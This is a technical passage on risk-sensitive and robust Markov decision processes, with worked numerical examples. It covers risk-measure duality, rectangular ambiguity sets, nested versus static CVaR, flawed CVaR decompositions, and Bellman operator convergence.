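Suppose the good and bad states are 4 apart. With ε = 0.1, the adversary can move only 0.025 of probability from one to the other, and the risky action is worth 8.75. If a state worth 2 lay at distance 1 from the good state, the adversary would move probability there instead, because that lowers the value by 8 per unit of distance rather than 2.5. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui et al., 2026) uses a scalar dual of this kind at each step. The search over λ is one-dimensional, but each trial value of λ still requires a search over y for every next state.

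The radii are not comparable across distances. To raise the risky action's chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.2, the adversary needs a radius of 0.1 in total variation, about 0.044 in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and 0.111 in chi-square distance. Distributions in a KL or chi-square ball give no probability to states that P cannot reach, so the safe action's value stays at 8.

The same theory covers combining a risk measure with an ambiguity set. *Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets* (2026) derives a dual, built from worst-case expectations, for the worst value of a convex risk measure over a convex uncertainty set. Combining the two can quickly compound the caution. A total-variation adversary with radius 0.1 doubles the risky action's chance of failure to 0.2, and CVaR at 0.2 then multiplies it by 5, to 1. The action scores 0, compared with 8 under the total-variation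 ball alone and 5 under CVaR alone.

### Soft penalties and hard sets

Entropic risk with a fixed β is not the worst case over any fixed set of models. If it were, doubling every value would double the entropic score, but entropic risk is not positively homogeneous. When the values are larger, the adversary chooses a model further from P, because the possible loss grows while the penalty for changing the model stays the same. At β = 0.2, doubling the values raises the chosen model's divergence from P from 0.41 to 1.58.

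Gonzales and colleagues use a simplified version of a result by Föllmer and Schied to show that the penalty and constraint forms of a convex risk measure are Lagrangian duals, with the risk parameter as the multiplier on the constraint. In the Kullback–Leibler case, each radius δ has a matching β for which both problems have the same worst-case model, but their values differ by δ/β.

This difference can change a decision. At β = 0.1, the entropic adversary raises the risky action's chance of failure to 0.23, which puts its model at a divergence of 0.073 from P. With the penalty included, the risky action scores 8.41, more than the safe one. In a hard ball of radius 0.073, the adversary chooses the same model, but no penalty is added, so the risky action scores 7.68, less than the safe one. Tuning β on one state and reporting the matching radius therefore does not describe a robust policy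 with that radius. The matching radius also varies from state to state with the spread of next-state values.

A hard set suits cases where data or physics supplies a region that probably contains the true model. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, recommend the soft form when no such region is available. The soft form allows every model but penalizes deviation from the nominal one. In the entropic case it also has a closed formula, so the backup needs no search over a multiplier.

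Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory from AI alignment research, uses functionals of this kind for learners whose true environment may lie outside every hypothesis they can represent. Instead of one probability distribution, the agent has a set of pairs (m, b), where m is a measure and b a non-negative constant. It values a payoff f at the lowest m(f) + b in the set, where m(f) is the integral of f under m. Their duality result matches such sets with monotone, concave functionals that meet some further regularity conditions. The constant b corresponds to the penalty D(q), but m need not have total mass 1, so translation invariance can fail. If we require translation invariance, the measures that determine the value are all probability distributions, and the functional takes the penalised form above. If we also require positive homogeneity, only a set of distributions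 remains. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* calls this a credal set, which infradistributions generalise.

### Risk-sensitive and robust decision processes

Applying the duality at every state and action extends it from a single backup to a whole decision problem. If the agent applies a coherent ρ to the next-state value at every step, the resulting problem is equivalent to a robust Markov decision process, in which an adversary picks a transition model from U(s,a) each time the agent acts. Takayuki Osogami made this connection in 2012 for certain coherent measures, and showed that exponential utility corresponds to a Kullback–Leibler penalty. Bäuerle and Glauner connected recursive risk measures to distributionally robust problems with general state spaces. They point out that the connection gives the recursive objective a global meaning, which is hard to see in its nested formula. Deng, Khan and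 Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, use the equivalence to bring error analysis from robust reinforcement learning to CVaR.

Zhang and colleagues extend the equivalence to convex risk measures. They prove that a risk-sensitive problem and a soft robust one have the same value functions and Q-functions whenever the soft robust problem's penalty is the conjugate of the risk measure. The adversary may change its model over time, but a stationary model is enough to reach the worst case, and a deterministic stationary policy is optimal for the agent.

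Their theorem depends on whether the risk measure covers the policy's randomness. Suppose an agent chooses the risky action with probability 0.1 and the safe one with probability 0.9. If CVaR at 0.2 covers only the next state, the policy's value is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.7. If it also covers the action, the worst fifth of outcomes consists of probability 0.01 at value 0 and 0.19 at value 8, so the value is 7.6. In the second calculation, the adversary changes how often the agent takes each action, and the models available to it depend on the policy. Zhang and colleagues use the first calculation, whose ambiguity set is the same for every policy. This lets them prove that exact policy gradient, which improves a policy in small steps along the gradient, reaches a global optimum in finite problems. They note that the older formulation may lack the property behind this guarantee. For deterministic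 policies, the two calculations agree.

The adversary can also be an opponent in a game. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves that robust decision processes in which the agent sees only part of the state are equivalent to partially observable two-player games. The result covers reward objectives and every law-invariant risk measure.

### Rectangularity

A transition model consists of one next-state distribution for each state-action pair. The robust backup minimises over each pair's distribution separately, which requires that the adversary can combine the separate answers into one permitted model. A set of models that allows every such combination is called (s,a)-rectangular. The term comes from geometry, where the x-coordinate of a point in a rectangle doesn't limit its y-coordinate.

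Ou and Bi's *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) dates the start of research on uncertain transition models to the 1970s. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) independently gave the subject its modern form by using rectangular sets and duality to extend value iteration to the robust case. Grand-Clément shows that when the sets are rectangular, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, even if the sets are not convex.

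Wiesemann and colleagues (2013) studied a weaker condition, s-rectangularity. The adversary still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may constrain one another. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 10 with probability p, another leads there with probability 1−p, and both otherwise lead to a state worth 0. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, an (s,a)-rectangular set lets the adversary use p = 0 for the first action and p = 1 for the second, so both are worth 0. An s-rectangular set can require the same p for both, in which case an agent that chooses between the actions by a fair coin flip gets 5 on average, whatever p is.

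Ou and Bi describe the difference as a game in which an (s,a)-rectangular adversary sees the action before it picks a model, while an s-rectangular adversary has to pick first. Randomising helps the agent only against the s-rectangular adversary. The backup is harder to compute in that case because the agent optimises over mixtures of actions while the adversary optimises over models. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reduces this step to a small number of structured projection problems when the adversary has a budget of deviation to divide among the actions in a state.

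### The charge of excess caution

Both conditions rule out a hidden parameter that affects several states. Suppose a market flips a fair coin to assign a trader to an umbrella stall or an ice-cream stall. The umbrella stall earns 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and the ice-cream stall earns 10 if it stays dry and nothing otherwise. The trader knows only that the chance of rain, p, is between 0.3 and 0.7. There is no discounting.

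For any single chance of rain p, the trader expects ½ × 10p + ½ × 10(1−p) = 5. The robust backup evaluates each stall separately, using a 0.3 chance of rain at the umbrella stall and a 0.7 chance at the ice-cream stall, so both are worth 3. No single forecast gives both chances of rain. If the trader could stay at home for a sure 4, the backup would give a higher value to staying home, although going to the market is worth 5 under every possible forecast.

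The backup also doesn't account for what an agent can learn. Grand-Clément gives an example in which one of two actions always leads to a rewarding state and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which one. An agent that tries one at random learns which is which from the first transition and acts correctly from then on. At γ = 0.9 its worst-case return is 4.29. The best policy without memory has to choose each action with probability 1/2 every time and gets 2.37, which is also the value the robust backup assigns.

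Rectangularity is useful because little else can be solved exactly at scale. Grand-Clément proves that a robust backup gives the correct optimal value for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting distribution only if the convex hull of the ambiguity set is s-rectangular. Without s-rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard. In his proof, adapted from Goh and co-authors, the agent earns a reward each time it visits one vertex of a graph, and the adversary chooses the transitions along the graph's edges. Subject to one constraint on the transitions, the adversary does best by leading the agent through every other vertex before it returns to the rewarded one. Deciding whether the adversary can do this is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

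For a fixed policy, the backup computes the worst case over the smallest rectangular set that contains the original set, so the computed value never exceeds the worst case over the original set. If the original set contains the true model with 95% probability, the policy achieves at least the computed value with at least 95% probability. This guarantee is more useful when the errors in different states have separate causes, such as separate samples for each transition. Even then, the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the most harmful direction at once. When the errors share one cause, such as the friction of a floor or the weather, the gap between the computed value and the worst case over the original set can be large enough to reverse a decision, as it does for the trader.

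Several compromises give up less. One limits how many times the adversary may depart from the nominal model during a run, and the backup stays tractable if the state also records the number of departures so far. Another builds all transitions from a few common factors and lets the adversary choose each factor separately. Grand-Clément notes that this version is tractable when rewards depend only on the current state and action, but NP-hard when they also depend on the next state. A third, k-rectangularity, allows links between states as long as past choices leave at most k different sets of possible models for the remaining states. It requires a finite horizon and an agent that observes the transition probabilities the adversary has used, not just the next state.

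## Risk at every step versus risk of the total return

A backup with a risk operator applies ρ again at every state the agent reaches, so it computes a nested risk, which is a risk measure of a risk measure, and so on down to the last step. Someone who asks for a cautious policy usually means the static risk, which applies the measure once to the total return. The two are equal for the expectation but differ for most other measures, sometimes by a large amount.

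### Two payments

Suppose an agent receives two independent, undiscounted payments in sequence, each equal to 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The total is 2 with probability 0.81, 1 with probability 0.18 and 0 with probability 0.01, so its mean is 1.8. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of runs includes all of the 0.01 probability of a total of 0 and 0.09 of the probability of a total of 1. The static CVaR is therefore (0.01 × 0 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 0.9.

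The nested calculation starts from the last payment. The worst tenth of its outcomes is exactly the failure, so the payment has a CVaR of 0. One step earlier, the agent faces a payment of 1 or 0 plus a future value of 0. The worst tenth is again the failure, so the nested CVaR is 0.

The nested value of 0 is the expected total if failure were certain at both steps, whereas the worst tenth of runs pays 0.9 on average. The nested adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 10 at each step, and so the probability of a two-step run by up to 100. This is enough to turn a 0.01 chance of two failures into a certainty. The static adversary can multiply the probability of a whole run by at most 10. Over T steps the nested adversary's limit is 1/α^T, so nested CVaR at level α can be as pessimistic as static CVaR at level α^T. For ten payments at α = 0.1, that level corresponds to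 the worst one in ten billion runs.

| Payments | Mean | Static CVaR at 0.1 | Nested CVaR at 0.1 | Per-step level at which nested CVaR matches the static value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 9 | 7.15 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 90 | 84.5 | 0 | 0.64 |

Over a long run, good and bad luck average out, so the static value approaches the mean in relative terms. The nested value does not, because translation invariance makes it the sum of the one-step CVaRs when the payments are independent. A per-step risk level that suits ten steps is therefore too cautious for a hundred.

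Nested CVaR is not always a lower bound on static CVaR at the same level. Suppose the first step leads to ruin, worth 0, with probability 0.25. Otherwise a second step pays 10 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. Half of all runs end with nothing, so the static CVaR at level 0.5 is 0. In the nested calculation, the second step has a CVaR of 3.33, and the worst half of the first step's outcomes averages 1.67, which is the nested CVaR.

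The nested value also depends on when information arrives. If the agent learned both payments together at the end, there would be only one step and the nested value would be 0.9. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (Osogami, 2012) gives the example of a traveller whose trip takes 10 minutes in normal traffic and between 20 and 80 minutes in busy traffic, which has probability 0.1. The worst half of trips averages 18 minutes. If the traveller learns the traffic condition just before leaving and applies this worst-half average in two stages, the result is 21 minutes, although the distribution of travel times is the same.

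### A plan that reverses

The usual argument for nested risk is time consistency. In *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, Shapiro and Pichler (2016) trace the idea to Bellman's principle that a decision maker should not later change a policy designed at the first stage. They call this principle rather vague because it doesn't specify which criterion the decision maker uses at later stages. In *Risk-Averse Optimal Paths*, Ruszczyński and Çavuş give a formal condition on the risk measures. If two reward streams agree up to some date, and the first is at least as good as the second from that date on, whatever has happened by then, the first must also be at least as good today.

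Static CVaR violates this condition. In an example from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, an agent chooses twice between a safe action that costs 5 and a risky one that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and costs 10 otherwise. At α = 0.1 and without discounting, the plans compare as follows:

- Taking the risky action twice gives 200, 90 or −20 with probabilities 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The static CVaR is 79. (The paper prints 7.9, which leaves out the division by 0.1.)
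- Taking each action once gives −15, in either order.
- Taking the safe action twice gives −10.

The best plan is to take the risk twice. After the first step, however, the agent faces a single choice, in which the safe action has a CVaR of −5 and the risky one has a CVaR of −10. If it applies the same criterion to the remaining step, it abandons the plan and plays safe. If it foresees this, it plays safe from the start and ends up with a total of −10.

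The reversal comes from resetting α to 0.1 halfway through. Bäuerle and Ott point out in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* that an agent can avoid it by keeping a threshold instead of a risk level. The optimisation form of CVaR penalises returns below a threshold η. If the agent fixes η at the start and adjusts it for the rewards received so far, its later choices agree with its original plan. It no longer minimises the risk of the remaining return at a constant α, but many users would not want it to.

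### Why nested risk has a Bellman equation

Nested risk satisfies the consistency condition because each ρ is monotone. If one continuation is at least as good as another in every next state, then ρ gives it at least as high a value now. The agent can therefore find the best continuation in each state separately, starting from the last step, without asking how it got there:

V_t(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γρ(V_{t+1}) }

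Translation invariance ensures that rewards already received don't affect the ranking of options, because they add the same constant to each. ρ must also depend on the current state and action but not on earlier ones, which is why Ruszczyński's risk measures are called "Markov". Under these conditions the best action depends only on the current state and the step, so some Markov policy is optimal among all policies, including those that remember the whole history. Çavuş and Ruszczyński derive the same kind of equations for undiscounted problems that eventually end. With discounting and no fixed horizon, the optimal policy no longer depends on the step if the backup is a contraction.

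Conversely, Fan and Ruszczyński (2014), in *Process-Based Risk Measures for Observable and Partially Observable Discrete-Time Controlled Systems*, show that risk measures satisfying their version of time consistency are equivalent to a collection of law-invariant one-step measures applied to functions of the next state. Requiring this kind of consistency therefore means using a nested objective.

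### Which static objectives have one

The expectation is both nested and static, and so is entropic risk without discounting. If X is the total return and Y is what the agent learns along the way, the logarithm in the inner measure cancels the exponential in the outer one:

ρ_β(ρ_β(X | Y)) = −(1/β) log E[E[exp(−βX) | Y]] = ρ_β(X)

With β = 1, the two payments are worth 1.68 by either calculation.

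*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) proves that there are essentially no other cases. It considers finite-horizon problems without discounting, where dynamic programming keeps the full distribution of the return at each state, rather than a single number, and picks the action whose distribution scores best. A score must have two properties for this procedure to always find the optimal policy.

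One is independence, which requires that if one gamble scores higher than another, mixing each with the same third gamble does not reverse the order. CVaR violates this condition. Suppose a coin pays 100 on heads, and on tails the agent chooses between the safe and risky actions from the previous example. After tails, the safe action has the better CVaR at 0.1, −5 against −10. Before the flip, the plan to play safe on tails scores −5, but the plan to take the risk scores 45, because the loss of 10 has probability only 0.05 and a gain of 100 fills the rest of the worst tenth. The best plan for tails therefore depends on what heads would have paid, which a recursion over the future cannot include.

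The other property is that adding the same constant to two gambles must not reverse their order, since the constant may be a reward the agent already has. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a continuous score with the independence property ranks gambles by the expectation of some utility function f. The second property then requires f(x + c) to rank gambles the same way as f(x) for every c, and only linear and exponential functions do this. The theorem does not cover quantiles, which are not continuous in the required sense, but quantiles also fail independence.

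The result concerns optimisation, and evaluating a fixed policy is easier. Marthe and colleagues recall that dynamic programming can compute any moment of the return, such as the variance, if it also tracks the lower moments. For CVaR, they approximate the return distribution at each state with N equally weighted points. The error grows at most with the square of the horizon and shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In a 70-step chain, the measured errors grew quadratically but were roughly five times smaller than the bound.

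With discounting, even the entropic risk measure gives different results when applied at every step than when applied to the total return. From step t on, the remaining return has weight γ^t, so an agent that wants the entropic risk of the whole discounted return has to use the parameter βγ^t at step t. Its policy then depends on time and becomes less cautious. If it instead applies a constant β to the remaining return at each step, its choices can reverse. Osogami compares a 0.3 chance of paying $1,000 in one year with a 0.1 chance of paying $2,000 in two years, at a discount factor of 0.92 a year. With β = 0.001 per dollar, the later payment is preferable today, but the earlier one is preferable a year from now, although the decision maker has learned nothing in between. The discounted entropic backup with a constant β avoids such reversals, but it computes a nested objective, not the entropic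 risk of the total return.

### Enlarging the state

Static CVaR still has an exact solution by dynamic programming if the state includes more information. Bäuerle and Ott start from the optimisation form and exchange the order of the two maximisations, over policies and over thresholds:

max over π of CVaR_α(G) = max over η of { η − (1/α) min over π of E[max(η − G, 0)] }

For a fixed η, the inner problem minimises an ordinary expectation, the average shortfall of the return G below η. The agent needs to know its current state and how much of η it has yet to earn. After it receives a reward r, the remaining threshold becomes (η − r)/γ, and the shortfall W satisfies

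W(s,η) = min over a of γ E[W(s', (η − r)/γ)]

with W(s,η) = max(η, 0) after the last step. An optimal policy depends on the history only through the state and the remaining threshold.

In the two-choice example, the best starting threshold is 90. If the first risky action yields 100, the remaining threshold falls to −10, and neither action can fall short of it. If the agent loses 10, the threshold rises to 100. The safe action would then fall short by 105 for certain and the risky one by 11 on average, so the agent takes the risky action again. A memoryless CVaR agent would take the safe action here.

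The drawback is that η is a continuous variable, so the agent must solve the problem over a range of thresholds and then search for the best starting value. The function it searches over is not concave in general, and Bäuerle and Ott call the practical computation quite hard. In their small example, a gambler with a capital of 5 plays five games, choosing the stakes and winning each game with probability 0.8. At a level of about 0.88, in the convention used here, the best policy stakes everything each time and ends with either 0 or 160. At 0.025, the best policy never bets. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a review of the control literature, also notes that algorithms with enlarged states typically need more computation than those with the original state.

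Adding a variable to the state also works for other static objectives. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) adds a remaining target to the state and minimises the probability of missing it. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) tracks the accumulated cost to handle static risk measures.

### A decomposition that failed

A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so it looks like a more convenient addition to the state than a threshold. In 2015 Yinlam Chow and co-authors proposed a value iteration method on this basis. It rests on an identity for static CVaR:

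CVaR_α(G) = min over ζ of Σ ζ(s) CVaR_{αζ(s)/p(s)}(G | s)

Here p(s) is the nominal probability that s comes next, and ζ(s) is the probability the adversary gives it, at most p(s)/α. If the adversary doubles the probability of a state, the risk level in that state doubles, so the adversary can distort the rest of the run less. Chow and co-authors added a maximisation over actions at each state. Many later algorithms use this method, including one for motion planning in automated vehicles.

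*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that the identity holds for a fixed policy, but the method can fail when it optimises the policy. In the paper's counterexample, α is 0.5 and the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent can take a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise. The worst half of runs averages 0 with the certain reward and −14 with the gamble. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the recursion returns 4.

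The error comes from the order of moves. In the actual problem, the agent commits to a policy first, and that policy determines which runs are the worst half. In the recursion, the adversary chooses ζ first and the agent responds. An adversary that puts probability z on state 1 sets the risk level there to z. The agent's best response is the sure 0 if z is below 0.6 and the gamble if z is above it. The adversary would prefer z = 1 against the sure 0 and z = 0.4 against the gamble, but the agent would respond to z = 1 with the gamble and to z = 0.4 with the sure 0. The adversary therefore does best at z = 0.6, where both actions give 4. A finer grid of risk levels does not help, because discretisation does not cause the gap.

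Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain the failure by analyzing policies whose actions depend on the running risk level. They prove that the recursion's value for such a policy is never below its true static CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is, which is the worse direction in high-stakes use. The two values are equal exactly when some assignment of risk levels to histories reproduces both the true worst case and the policy's actions. In the counterexample, the worst case for the sure 0 requires a risk level of 1 in state 1, but the policy would gamble at that level.

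The method was also supposed to give a single policy that is optimal for every starting risk level. Godbout and Durand give a problem in which this is impossible for deterministic policies. Starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state with the same running level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

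Hau and colleagues find that a similar decomposition of entropic value at risk fails even for evaluating a fixed policy, and they give a corrected version for that case. The decomposition of value at risk also works for optimising the policy, because it takes a maximum over the split of risk levels, which can be swapped with the maximum over policies. Methods that add accumulated rewards to the state remain correct because they do not use the faulty step.

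### Acting greedily on a learned distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of the return from each state and action, not just its mean. To act cautiously, several deep reinforcement learning methods choose the action whose return distribution has the best CVaR in each state, since this takes only a small change to an existing algorithm. Zhou and colleagues argue that this rule does not optimise the static objective for any distortion measure other than the mean.

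In the two-choice counterexample, the greedy rule selects the safe action at the second step and, because of that later choice, at the first step too. The agent ends up with −10, whereas taking both risks would give a CVaR of 79.

In this case the greedy policy is optimal for nested CVaR, but not in general. Suppose the agent can take a sure 0.5 instead of the two payments from the start of this section. The greedy rule values the payments at 0.9, the CVaR of their total, so the agent refuses the 0.5. Under nested CVaR the payments are worth 0, so the agent should take the 0.5. The greedy rule measures static risk from each state onwards but ignores the past when choosing how to continue, so the resulting policy need not be optimal for either objective.

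Zhou and colleagues propose an alternative, Trajectory Q-Learning, which learns the distribution of the whole run's return given the history so far and uses a policy that depends on that history. This targets the right objective, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of a run. For CVaR, Bäuerle and Ott's result implies that the policy could depend on just the state and a remaining threshold instead of the full history. The greedy rule may still be useful for other purposes. Marthe and colleagues (2023) note that in some experiments it improved the expected return and sped up convergence, possibly because it changes how the agent explores.

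### The case for each

The argument for static risk is that it answers the questions people ask about the total return. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a farmer who wants to know the chance that the harvest will fall below 2 tons, or the yield to count on with 90% confidence. Both questions concern the whole season. They object that nested measures usually approximate static ones poorly, and that a nested value is harder to interpret because it depends on more than the distribution of the return. For example, an agent's designer cannot use a nested CVaR of 0 to tell a regulator how often runs go badly.

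The nested objective is easy to interpret only as a worst case over a rectangular set of models. This is a good reason to use it when the model may be wrong at every step, but a weak one when the concern is bad luck over a whole run. The objective still has large practical advantages, since it needs no extra state variables, its optimal policy is Markov, and a plan that is optimal at the start stays optimal at later steps. A designer who uses it as a substitute for static risk should at least simulate the resulting policy and report the static CVaR of its returns, because the per-step risk level is a poor guide to that value.

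Marthe and colleagues target static risk without enlarging the state. Without discounting, entropic risk has an exact recursion for every β, and the optimal policy changes only at a finite number of values of β. Their algorithm finds all the optimal policies, and the designer picks the one that does best on the chosen static measure. In the two-choice problem, the entropic agent takes both risks if β is below about 0.46 and plays safe twice above that. The two policies have static CVaRs of 79 and −10, so this procedure finds the optimal plan, which the greedy rule misses.

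The best entropic policy is not always optimal for CVaR. Entropic value at risk is never higher than CVaR at the same level, so maximising it gives a lower bound on the policy's CVaR. The bound is tighter when the return takes many different values, which is also when using the enlarged state takes the most computation.

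## Monotonicity, translation invariance and convergence

Monotonicity and translation invariance ensure that nested risk satisfies a Bellman equation, and that repeating the discounted backup converges to that equation's solution from any starting guess.

### A proof in three lines

Take any two value functions V and W, and let ‖V − W‖∞ be their largest difference over all states. Then

V ≤ W + ‖V − W‖∞

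ρ(V) ≤ ρ(W) + ‖V − W‖∞

|ρ(V) − ρ(W)| ≤ ‖V − W‖∞

The first line restates the definition of the largest difference. The second applies ρ to both sides, which is valid because monotonicity preserves the inequality and translation invariance moves the constant outside. The third follows by swapping V and W. So ρ is 1-Lipschitz in the sup norm, meaning it never magnifies the largest difference between two value functions.

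The proof doesn't use concavity, so it covers value at risk, distortion measures with any g, and the partly risk-seeking operators that Shen and colleagues allow. It also covers the two-layer operators of Han and colleagues, because the composition of two monotone, translation-invariant operators is also monotone and translation-invariant.

The rest of the argument is the same as for the ordinary backup, so r(s,a) + γρ(V) is a γ-contraction with exactly one fixed point, both for evaluating a policy and for finding the best one. Kopa and Šmíd (2022), in *Contractivity of Bellman Operator in Risk Averse Dynamic Programming with Infinite Horizon*, reach this conclusion for coherent measures by a longer route through the dual representation. They also give an error bound that a program can compute as it runs:

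‖V_n − V⋆‖∞ ≤ γⁿ/(1−γ) × ‖V₁ − V₀‖∞

Rawat's machine example can be made risk-sensitive by replacing the expectation with CVaR at level 0.5. A good machine that is kept wears out in the worst half of outcomes, so the backup treats wear as certain. The best policy still keeps a good machine and replaces a worn one, but the values of the good and worn states fall from 5.34 and 4.31 to 2.89 and 2.11. Starting from zero, every backup after the first multiplies the largest error by exactly 0.9, so the contraction rate cannot be improved in general. The error falls below 0.01 after 51 backups, while Kopa and Šmíd's bound guarantees this after 66.

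The sup norm is useful only when values are bounded. For unbounded costs, Shen and colleagues use weighted norms, which divide the difference between two value functions at each state by a weight that is larger at states with large costs.

### Policy improvement and the older theory

Monotonicity also helps prove that policy iteration converges. Suppose a policy π has the value function V_π, and a new policy π' chooses the action with the highest Q-value under V_π in every state. One backup of V_π under π' gives values at least as high as V_π in every state. By monotonicity, each further backup gives values at least as high as the one before. Because the backup is a contraction, these values converge to the value function of π', so π' is at least as good as π in every state. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so repeating this step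 must stop at an optimal policy.

These arguments are older than risk-sensitive reinforcement learning. In 1965 David Blackwell showed that an operator T on bounded functions is a contraction if it is monotone and if adding a constant c ≥ 0 to its input raises its output by at most γc. Eric Denardo built a general theory of dynamic programming on contraction mappings in 1967. In papers from 1975 and 1977, Dimitri Bertsekas kept monotonicity but did not require contraction, which gives a weaker theory for a larger class of problems. *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (2016) belongs to this second line of work. The discounted risk-sensitive backup meets Blackwell's conditions, so existing theory already establishes its convergence.

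### Without monotonicity

The mean-variance criterion gave a score of −20 to the gamble that never paid less than 0, so a better next state can lower an action's value. This failure of monotonicity also breaks the contraction, because a translation-invariant ρ has a sup-norm Lipschitz constant of 1 only if it is monotone. To see why, suppose the constant is 1, V ≥ W at every state, and c is the largest gap between them. Then V − c/2 is within c/2 of W at every state, so ρ(V) − c/2 ≥ ρ(W) − c/2, and therefore ρ(V) ≥ ρ(W).

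For the mean minus the variance, the tangent weights at the gamble between 0 and 10 were 5.5 and −4.5. Their absolute values sum to 10, so near this gamble the operator can magnify a small difference in values tenfold. A discount factor of 0.9 reduces this only to ninefold.

The damage can be severe even with one state. Suppose the state pays 10 on every visit, after which the process returns to it with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends with value 0. At γ = 0.9 the mean-variance backup is

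V ← 10 + 0.9 (V/2 − V²/4)

This equation has two fixed points, about 5.56 and −8. Value iteration from zero gives 10, then −8, and stays at −8, although the agent always collects at least 10. A stopping test that checks only whether the values have stopped changing would not detect this error.

### Without translation invariance

The proof above needs only one consequence of translation invariance, that adding c ≥ 0 to every value raises ρ by at most c. If ρ can rise by as much as Lc, the backup has a Lipschitz constant of γL, and the proof guarantees convergence only when γL < 1.

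For example, the certainty equivalent of an agent with logarithmic utility is exp(E[log X]). For a fair coin flip between x and y it equals √(xy), and adding a small amount to both outcomes raises it by (x + y)/(2√(xy)) times that amount. If all next-state values lie between 5 and 10, this factor, L, is at most 1.06. At γ = 0.9, γL is then 0.95, and the backup is still a contraction as long as its output stays in that range. If values can be as low as 1, L can reach 1.74 and γL 1.57, so contraction is no longer guaranteed.

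Suppose a state gives no reward, and a fair coin flip leads either back to it or to a state worth 10. The equation is V = 0.9√(10V), which has two solutions, 0 and 8.1. Value iteration converges to 8.1 from any positive start but stays at 0 if it starts there, as it usually does. The operator is monotone and concave here, so neither property can replace translation invariance. Starting from 5 instead avoids the problem, because the values then stay between 5 and 10.

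### Where to put the discount

Whether the discount factor goes inside or outside the risk measure matters only for measures that are not positively homogeneous. For entropic risk with β = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the risky action in the running example has γρ(V) = 6.78 and ρ(γV) = 6.96.

Applying the discount inside ρ rather than outside can change the decision. The safe action is worth 7.2 either way, and both versions choose it at β = 0.2. At β = 0.16, the risky action scores 7.13 with the discount outside and 7.26 with it inside, so only the inside version chooses it. When ρ is concave and ρ(0) = 0, the inside version is never more cautious than the outside version, because γV is a weighted average of V and 0, and concavity then gives ρ(γV) ≥ γρ(V).

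Repeating each backup gives a different nested objective:

- Discount outside: r₀ + γρ(r₁ + γρ(r₂ + …))
- Discount inside: r₀ + ρ(γ(r₁ + ρ(γ(r₂ + …))))

With the discount outside, the agent evaluates the risk of the next state's value in next-step units, then discounts the certainty equivalent. With the discount inside, it discounts the next state's value to current-step units, then evaluates the risk. Both backups are γ-contractions and lead to stationary policies. For entropic risk, they differ only by a factor of γ in β. Shen and colleagues put the discount outside.

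A third objective states every reward in the units of the first step:

r₀ + ρ(γr₁ + ρ(γ²r₂ + …))

For entropic risk, this equals the risk of the total discounted return, so the agent becomes less cautious over time, as in the previous section. With β = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, an agent that met the running example at its first or second step would choose the safe action, but one that met it later would choose the risky one. *Distributional dynamic risk measures in Markov decision processes* (2022) notes this difficulty: naively combining convex risk measures with discounted total costs lacks time consistency. Without discounting, the three objectives are the same, and Osogami notes that dynamic programming then doesn't need positive homogeneity.

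### Long-run averages

Some tasks, such as managing a queue or a fleet of vehicles, have no natural discount factor, and the goal is the highest average reward per step, g. The Bellman equation becomes

g + V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + ρ(V) }

Here V measures how much better it is to start in one state than in another, and it is unique only up to an added constant. Without γ, the three-line proof gives a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the backup never increases the distance between two value functions but does not always reduce it. For example, if two value functions differ by a constant, the backup leaves that difference unchanged because it is translation invariant.

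The remedy is to ignore constants by measuring functions with the span, which is the largest value minus the smallest. The span is a seminorm, which behaves like a norm except that non-zero constant functions also have size zero. Averaging shrinks the span when the next-state distributions of different states overlap. In the machine example, keeping a good machine leads to each state with probability 0.5, while replacing a worn one always leads to a good machine. The two distributions share half their probability, so each backup halves the error in the difference between the two values. The difference converges to 1, and the average reward is 0.5.

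Risk aversion can remove this overlap. Under CVaR at 0.5, a good machine always wears out and a worn one always becomes good, so the two distributions do not overlap. The correct difference between the values is 0.75 and the risk-adjusted average is 0.25. Value iteration from zero does not converge to them, because the difference alternates between 0.8 and 0.7 forever. It would converge in this example if each step moved the values only halfway towards the backup.

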